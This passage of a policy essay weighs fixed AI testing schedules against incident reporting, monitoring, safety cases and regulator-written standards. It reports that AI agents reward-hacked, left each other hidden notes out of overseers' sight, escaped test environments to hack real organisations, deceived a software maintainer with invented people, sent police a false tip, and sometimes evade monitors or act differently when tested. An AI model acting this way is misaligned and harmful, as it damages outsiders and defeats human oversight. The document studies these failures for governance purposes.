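| Rising steadily, with no age at which it takes off | 5% |
| Low when new, then quickly reaching a constant level; constant throughout; or high when new, then roughly constant | 89% together |

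At most 11% of the components could benefit from an age limit. A limit was useless for the other 89% and could do harm, because newly overhauled parts often fail early. The parts that wore out included tyres, brake pads and the aircraft's structure, which helps to explain why a fixed schedule worked for corrosion.

An age limit can add a lot of maintenance while preventing relatively few failures. Without a limit, United could expect about 552 failures in a million operating hours from one type of jet engine. Overhauling every engine at 2,000 hours would cut that to about 416, but it would also send 302 working engines to the workshop, raising total workshop visits from 552 to 718.

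These figures concern overhaul and replacement, but an AI test is more like an inspection. Nowlan and Heap preferred regular inspections wherever they would work, and set three conditions for them. Mechanics must be able to detect that a part is losing its resistance to a specific kind of failure. A set task must be able to detect a defined warning point. The time between the warning and the failure must be reasonably consistent, since otherwise no inspection interval is safe. Larkfield's break-in test arguably meets the first two conditions, but meets the third only when models improve steadily. An inspection can't meet any of these conditions for a failure that nobody has described.

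Nowlan and Heap had several answers for parts that no inspection could protect. If a part could fail without the crew noticing, mechanics should check regularly whether it had already failed. If a failure could endanger lives and no task reduced the risk enough, engineers had to redesign the part, which they could usually do by adding a backup so that a single failure would cost money but not endanger anyone. Where only money was at stake, the airline could let the part run to failure and collect data.

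They also expected surprises, and treated the maintenance programme of a new aircraft as a first draft. For example, one engine model had two critical failures within three months, about a year after it entered service. Engineers traced both to worn turbine blades, introduced frequent inspections for loose ones and designed a better blade. These checks prevented further failures of that kind, and the airline dropped the inspections about three years later, when the new blades had removed the problem. Learning this way depends on surviving the first failure. Aircraft usually do, because they have backups, but a developer can't count on the same for an AI failure on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic.

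In another case, disks inside an engine were breaking and no inspection could show which would break next. The airline had pilots apply takeoff thrust while holding the aircraft on its brakes at the end of the runway. Several disks broke there, which was expensive but much less dangerous than a break in flight. AI developers apply the same principle when they test for dangerous abilities in sealed environments, and it works only while the environment stays sealed.

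### Three sets of tests that went wrong

| Who ran the tests | First known sign | What the models did to outsiders | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 8: an agent tries to reach the internet from a closed environment | Broke into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Security alert on July 19 |
| Anthropic | April: earliest break-in | Broke into three organisations | Review on July 23–24 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25: first unsanctioned action | Tried to put malicious code into public software and to deceive the person checking it | Security alert on July 28 |

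#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began using a service meant for downloading software to leave each other notes during training runs in May. By May 26, some had also found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time, but the people who led the security response in July did not know about the message board.

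A monitoring tool gave another warning on June 27, when it flagged unusual activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The overloaded download service crashed on July 4. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted its evaluations on July 7. Agents rebuilt the board the next day, and on July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

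A test date tied to release would not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Larkfield's 90-day repeat interval would not have helped either, because the break-in came only 60 days after the first note on May 12. After OpenAI cleared the board, agents rebuilt it and, three days later, broke into Hugging Face. Because these two gaps were so different, even a developer that knew to look for such a board could not have used them to set a safe interval.

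OpenAI had partly foreseen the danger. It had designed the controls on its test environment to prevent unauthorised network traffic, among other risks, but the risks it lists do not include separate agents pooling their work. It did not create an evaluation of how readily models attack the systems around them until after the incident.

#### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests. The models mistook real companies for part of the exercise and broke into them. In one case a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in another a model's malicious software ran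 on 15 real systems.

Here too the harm came from the tests, so an earlier test date would only have brought it forward. Nobody was checking for this failure, because both companies believed the environment was closed. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. This is mostly convincing, although the oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. A schedule of model tests would not have revealed the open connection, because finding it required checking the test environment itself.

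#### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

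Pre-release testing of Mythos 5 was already over. Anthropic's published system card for the model included two tests of its ability to find new software flaws, but scores on those tests are poor evidence of whether a model will deceive a stranger to finish a task. AISI's protocol did not anticipate the behaviour either. The institute had deliberately allowed agents internet access and had not thought it necessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

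According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic later reviewed the case and found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people.

The Associated Press also lists a failure unrelated to hacking. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police website marked it as spam. A testing protocol is very unlikely to include a test for this kind of failure.

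### What clean results prove

Suppose Larkfield does think of a particular failure, tests for it 300 times and never sees it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so Larkfield can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
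|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. Repeat tests lower the bound only if the model stays the same. Four rounds of 300 tests with no failures would bring it down to 0.25%, but if Larkfield retrains the model between rounds, the earlier results apply to a different model.

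Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300 runs would have a 98.7% chance of showing no break-ins, and Larkfield would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs used the same scenario, in which the made-up target shared its name with a real website. Runs on other scenarios might have missed that problem, no matter how many there were. At AISI, an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used, so one bad run made others more likely.

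A bigger difficulty is that the limit applies only to use that resembles the test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could drop more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT. A clean result with those protections would therefore have given little assurance to a team running the same models without them. In AISI's tests, agents had open internet access and developers' misuse filters were off, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This category is broader than Anthropic's break-ins, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they do show that a model's failure rate has to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured.

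Since models can also recognise a test and behave differently, even repeated clean results may show only how they behave when tested.

### What to add to a schedule

The simplest addition to a fixed schedule is a retest after every incident, like the trigger in Larkfield's protocol for any unauthorised entry into a real system. A retest like this depends on somebody noticing the incident. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April and the company found it in late July, so the trigger would have been about three months late. The retest also has to cover more than the fault that caused the incident. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but agents then found a different one, which a retest of the old routes would have missed.

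#### Sharing reports of near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have done harm but did not. The best evidence for sharing reports of near misses is how quickly Anthropic found its own incidents once it knew what to look for. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three cases by the next day. If OpenAI had told other developers about the June 27 alert, they could have started looking more than three weeks earlier. But a warning does not always change what others do in time. AISI's agents began misbehaving on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

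Current reporting rules would probably not have produced a report in June. California officials said even the attack itself fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research group. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. OpenAI voluntarily commissioned one from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so the investigation did not cover the warnings in May and June.

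Lower thresholds would bring in more near misses but could make the important ones harder to find. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, the newsletter post *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. A small agency could not investigate them all.

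Rules that cover only the largest developers would also leave a gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models could power a program that adapts as it spreads from device to device. Frontier developers might not know if someone released such a program.

#### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring can run between scheduled tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which checks the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would catch an unfamiliar failure.

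OpenAI had such monitors before the attack and used them on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. When another tool raised an alert in June, the evaluation continued. A law that requires monitoring would therefore have to specify which activities it covers and who must stop them after an alert. Agents can also target the monitors themselves. OpenAI has tested its systems against agents that try to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

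#### Open-ended testing by experts

Specialists who work without a script can look for failures that nobody has listed. Business Standard reports that in November Anthropic criticised single-question tests that count a model's refusals, because problems may appear only as a conversation develops. A tester who follows up on odd answers has a better chance of finding these problems.

The results of unscripted testing depend heavily on the testers and how much time they have. Two good teams may find different problems, and a team that finds nothing can't easily show how hard it looked. Unscripted tests can also be dangerous. AISI learned something new and important about Mythos 5, but only a stranger's intervention kept the malicious code out of a public project. A regulator could still require, say, ten days of unscripted expert work in every round of testing, inside a properly closed environment.

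#### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For its July evaluations, OpenAI might have argued that the tests could not harm outsiders because the agents could not reach the internet, and that the agents could not reach it because engineers had secured the download service.

A safety case lets people see what a conclusion depends on. By June 27, staff knew that agents were using the download service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. With a safety case, they would have seen that this undermined the argument for running the tests at all, which they could not have seen from Larkfield's list of test dates.

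A safety case can address only the dangers its writers have thought of. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before the attack, and a reviewer in April would probably have accepted a safety case for it. A polished safety case might even have made people slower to believe the alert.

#### A duty to revise the schedule

AISI's outdated judgement about internet access suggests another rule, which would require developers to write down each assumption behind their schedule and confirm it again for every new model. Someone would then have to ask whether a precaution that suited last year's models was still enough, although the rule would not reveal an unknown failure.

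A duty to revise the schedule can also become an excuse to loosen it, as Anthropic's longer testing interval in 2024 showed, so whoever approves the schedule should see the reasons for each change. Revisions also tend to follow the latest incident, and each is likely to add a test. United's engineers dropped the turbine-blade inspections when they no longer needed them. AI developers would likewise have to retire tests, or their testers would spend scarce time on solved problems.

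### What fixed dates are still good for

A developer that follows a fixed schedule will keep catching failures that people already understand, a list that grows with every incident. One example is *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to get a better score instead of doing the task. OpenAI names it as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack, since the agents were looking for answers to their tests. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Any developer can now add a test to its schedule that checks what its model does with an impossible task.

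Running the same test on every model also produces comparable records. Gray Swan, a security company, runs its own benchmarks on new releases for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. In its reward-hacking test of 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest share, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A customer or regulator can act on a difference that large. The low score is less informative, because the test uses ordinary tasks and OpenAI's agents misbehaved on nearly impossible ones.

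Such comparisons are much harder with developers' own results. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) found in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that companies usually publish scores or summaries without enough detail for an outsider to rerun the test. A common schedule could fix this by requiring the same records from every developer.

Fixed dates also make it harder to skip a test under commercial pressure. Larkfield's testers let August 2 pass because they were busy with the next model, not because anyone had concluded that the old one was safe. A rule to test "when appropriate" would let a manager with a launch deadline keep postponing the test, whereas a fixed date means the manager has to break the rule openly or ask for an extension. This argument is based on incentives rather than a count of skipped tests, but it applies to any company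 that earns more by releasing sooner.

Finally, fixed dates are useful for checking safeguards, even when nobody can predict how a model will fail. Nowlan and Heap's regular checks for hidden failures served the same purpose. A safeguard that breaks silently at a random moment stays broken, on average, for half the time between checks, which is 45 days if developers check every 90 days and three and a half days if they check weekly. A weekly check of whether Anthropic's test environment could reach the internet would probably have exposed the open connection within days of its first use. The same check might well have found nothing at OpenAI, because the agents got out through flaws nobody yet knew about.

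## Are schedules written by industry weaker than a regulator's?

Rules written by industry can be weak, but they aren't always. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a US commission found that the oil industry's drilling standards had fallen to a level almost any company could meet. But when some US states required factories to write their own pollution plans, those factories cut their pollution more than other factories did. No country has used both industry-written and regulator-written AI testing schedules for long enough to compare them.

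### What developers bring to the drafting

The people building a model are usually the first to know that a rule is out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released that autumn, was almost certainly trained with fewer, but it outperformed many frontier models at programming. OpenAI's engineers could have foreseen this far more easily than legislators could.

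Ball and Ramakrishnan also complain that the government lacks technical expertise. People in the industry share this worry about the federal AI testing centre, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), though they have an interest in saying so.

A drafting group can replace a broken test within weeks, much faster than an American agency can usually amend a rule. Developers also know which tests they can run. If an official required 300 runs of an exercise in which a model manages a mock company for a week, the testing would take six weeks even with 50 copies running at once. A developer would spot the problem immediately, but it could point it out in a comment on the official's draft, so this knowledge is a better argument for consulting developers than for letting them write the rules.

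Companies may also comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects developers to want their models tested because it would show that they matter. He called it a "prestige kind of asset" (quoted by TechCentral). Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument about competition for staff in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He gives no count of the practices that spread this way, and a practice that attracts recruits may not be the one that best reduces risk.

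Some people also fear that officials might misuse the power to write the rules. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that the government could use such orders against any company that became "inconvenient". A published standard would at least tell developers in advance what they had to pass, whether industry or the government wrote it.

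### How a joint draft goes soft

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, and two competitors have to agree on an action level for the 50 break-in exercises. Their best models score 11, 13 and 17. At Larkfield's own action level of 15, the third company would have to restrict its model, so it insists on 20. The other two accept because a higher level also lets their models score higher before they have to restrict them. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, but none of the three companies has to restrict its model.

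A regulator that sees only the number 20 may not know that it is lenient. If the regulator relies on the drafting group for years, its staff get little practice in designing tests and good testers have less reason to work there, so it loses the ability to judge the drafts it approves.

Industry drafting can also put newcomers at a disadvantage, because established companies can choose tests that suit the models and staff they already have. Testing would also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, though a regulator's schedule could cost just as much. If a full round of testing costs $3 million and the schedule requires four a year, the $12 million bill is 2.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.03% for one earning $40 billion.

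Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, thinks a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover to appear to be doing something". According to TechCentral, he points out that the international bodies that set standards for banks and for preventing money laundering worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

### Where the main figures stand

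OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called in September for mandatory national safety requirements and for leading developers to work together on industry standards, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. He supports the independent assessments in the FRONTIER Act, but OpenAI hasn't endorsed the whole bill. The company has also argued for democratically accountable standards to replace the present system, in which developers largely set their own rules, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and regulatory approach...*. The planned standards authority would not be democratically accountable, because it would have no government oversight.

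Hassabis has left open whether his proposed standards body would be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat.

Amodei trusts industry less, even though his company is helping to plan the new authority. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his proposals. The government, or private testers it authorises, would test and audit frontier models. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally.

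These proposals give the final decision to public officials but do not specify who would write the tests. An agency that could block a model might still rely on an action level that three companies had negotiated. The blogger thezvi supports the proposals but doubts they would have much effect, because a developer could probably game a required risk report. Government-written rules would have the same problem unless someone could reject a poor report.

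Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. That approach would avoid a standard designed around three competitors, but it would leave Meta to judge its own models. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve.

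Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours government review. But reviewers need criteria, and an agency with too few testers might well take its criteria from the industry.

The most direct challenge to industry drafting has come from California, where Newsom released expert recommendations on November 18 that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state can build on SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on outside assessors that were pending in 2025 and are now law.

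### Would a joint schedule break competition law?

Competition (antitrust) law limits agreements between rival companies. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", where established companies make it harder for others to enter the market. A legal briefing on Mondaq reports both positions.

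Ferguson's suspicion has some historical support. In 1980 a private American association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers' conduct from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely copied the code into their own laws.

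Companies that openly lobby a government for a rule are usually protected from antitrust liability. A private body whose members stand to gain from the result does not get that protection automatically, but it can still write standards lawfully if the standards improve safety more than they restrict competition. Congress made this easier in 2004 by reducing the damages that courts can impose on standards bodies that register with the authorities, but the reduction does not cover the companies that take part.

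Developers who agree to run the same break-in exercises every 90 days do little to restrict competition, as long as newcomers can get the tests on fair terms. Agreeing to delay new models is much riskier, because competitors would be jointly holding back what they sell. The case for an exemption from competition law is therefore stronger for joint delays than for testing schedules. Developers could avoid most of the problem by drafting a proposal and letting a regulator decide whether to impose it.

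### Factories that wrote their own pollution plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that require companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to reduce them, with examples from food processing, chemical safety and toxic pollution. They argued that this approach makes most sense when companies differ a lot and the government can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. But the difficulty of measuring harm also makes it hard to tell whether a company's plan is any good.

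*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) measured the effect of laws in fourteen US states that required manufacturers to write plans for reducing toxic pollution, but generally didn't force them to carry the plans out. The study tracked about 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants that had to plan, although the effect faded after about six years.

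This is fairly good evidence that a duty to plan can change behaviour, because the comparison accounts for national trends and differences between plants. It can't completely rule out other differences between the 14 states and the rest. The plants also reported their own releases, and only if they used more than a threshold amount of a chemical. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear found that this threshold might explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases there.

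Planning may have worked partly because it saved money, since a plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability usually has to delay a product, so it has less reason to look hard for one. Regulators also lack a measure of AI risk as clear as pounds of toxic waste. Because each plant wrote its own plan, the study is better evidence about laws like SB 53 than about a schedule that competitors write together.

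The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in the US in 1988, is closer to the planned AI standards authority. Members of the trade association promised to follow common safety and environmental codes, but at first faced no serious penalty for ignoring them. King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. The programme may not have caused the difference, since dirtier companies may have had more reason to join, but there was no sign that codes without penalties led members to pollute less.

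### The oil industry's safety standard

Offshore drilling is a closer match for the plan to make AI schedules binding than any of these cases. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published a voluntary standard for managing offshore safety, including how companies should analyse hazards, control changes to equipment and investigate accidents. In 2009 the federal regulator proposed to make four parts of the standard compulsory.

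On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. That October, the regulator made the industry's entire voluntary standard compulsory and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. Making a standard law within six months of the explosion would have been much harder if the regulator had needed to write one from scratch.

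The presidential commission that investigated the disaster harshly criticized how API wrote standards. It thought API's lobbying for the industry compromised its work on safety. API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost all companies could easily reach. Because the government had relied on API's work for its own rules, those rules were weaker too.

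The regulator first let companies audit themselves, then tightened the rule in 2013 to require independent auditors. An industry body that API had set up accredited them. AI could easily end up with the same arrangement, since the planned standards authority would certify auditors as well as write standards.

It is hard to say how much safer the 2010 rule made drilling, because blowouts on that scale are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence. The standard also mainly covers how a company manages risk, whereas an AI testing schedule would set what a test measures and how often it is run. Regulators could spot a lenient number more easily than a weak management procedure, but only if they knew what the number should be.

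### Boeing's judgement of its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had written the safety rules, but it let Boeing employees judge on its behalf whether much of the aircraft met them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

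During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but it didn't update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about that either, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee.

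The same report cites a survey of the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over these employees and over which safety decisions it delegates.

The FAA wrote the standards in this case, so it isn't evidence that industry writes weak ones. It shows what can happen when a company judges its own product and the regulator no longer has enough information to disagree. An AI developer that sets its own action level, runs its own tests and interprets the results has even more freedom than Boeing had. The change to MCAS resembles a developer giving a model a powerful new tool after testing it. A schedule with a trigger for such changes would at least have required a new assessment.

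### Safeguards against a weak draft

#### An independent majority

The independent majority that Hassabis wants on his standards body would help, but industry could easily overcome a bare majority. On a board of nine with five independent members, the four from industry would need only one more vote to loosen a test. If loosening a test also required the consent of at least three independent members, industry would have to persuade most of them.

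Independence also depends on who appoints the experts and where they get their information. Five professors who see only the results developers choose to show them might approve the limit of 20 in good faith.

#### Rejection and replacement

A regulator that can only reject drafts may be in a weak position. If no schedule is in force, each rejection lets developers carry on without one, and those that dislike testing gain from the delay. A regulator that can write its own schedule removes that advantage, as Australia's online-safety regulator showed when it wrote two standards itself. The threat to do so works only if the regulator employs people who could write an AI testing schedule.

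Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed in August 2026 that the government write the standards from the start. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should have "real input", but distinguishes this from writing the standards. Evidence that one company can carry out a safety measure would help the regulator decide what to require of everyone. The regulator could require more than average industry practice, and even more than any developer currently does.

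ARI also addresses the loss of skill. Government examiners would always do a share of the testing in every area of risk, even if a good private market developed. Private assessors could eventually check whether a developer was following its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough. If there was a disagreement about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to pause the work in question until it was settled. That would give developers a strong reason to submit a convincing draft, but it could also give a great deal of power to officials who were slow or objected for poor reasons.

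#### Published dissent

The drafting group could be required to publish its votes and any dissenters' reasons. In the invented negotiation, a tester who had argued for an action level of 15 could explain why 20 was too high. The regulator would then know to examine the action level, even if it had missed the problem itself. Under US federal policy on private standards, drafting bodies are already expected to consider objections and explain their decisions to the objectors.

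Publishing dissent would take little work and would be particularly useful to a regulator with few experts. But employees may not want to contradict their company in public, so the group would need members who don't depend on developers for their jobs. Some details would also have to stay confidential, especially those that would help someone carry out an attack.

#### A level that can't fall

ARI would not allow the regulator to lower safety standards below a level it had already set. Better science could justify relaxing a technical requirement, but only if the public's safety margin did not shrink. This would stop developers from weakening commitments whenever they became inconvenient.

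Comparing schedules by their safety margins can be difficult, because the regulator may have to decide which margin is larger without knowing for certain. Suppose the joint schedule requires a test every 90 days that finds a dangerous ability 70% of the time. Testers then develop a new test that finds it 90% of the time but takes so much longer that they want to run it every 180 days. Two rounds of the old test would find the ability 91% of the time, slightly more often than one round of the new test, but only if the old test's misses are pure chance. If the old test keeps missing the same abilities, the new one is much better at finding them, but running it half as often could leave a danger undiscovered for twice as long.

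A permanent minimum may also make developers fight harder to keep the first one low, since they could never get it reduced. To counter this, ARI would have the regulator decide the minimum and allow it to raise the minimum in each later round. The scheme, including the minimum, would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### What the Commons committee recommended

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to test their models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on developers' cooperation because it can't compel them to provide access. That weakness became obvious when Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model.

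In October 2026 a House of Commons committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but they used different safety thresholds, and each judged whether its own models met its thresholds.

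*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to require that verification. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could also pause risky training and tests, or block a model's release.

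The committee would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits they set. Developers could still propose tests and intervals, but they would have to show that these kept the risk within the ministers' limits. That would fill the largest gap in the companies' current frameworks, most of which barely define an acceptable level of risk.

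Enforcement would be difficult because most leading developers are based in the United States or China, as the committee acknowledges. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to make a Californian company test a model before its own staff used it. The government has been more cautious, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has so far only asked the companies to cooperate. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, and that AISI will publish proposed international standards.
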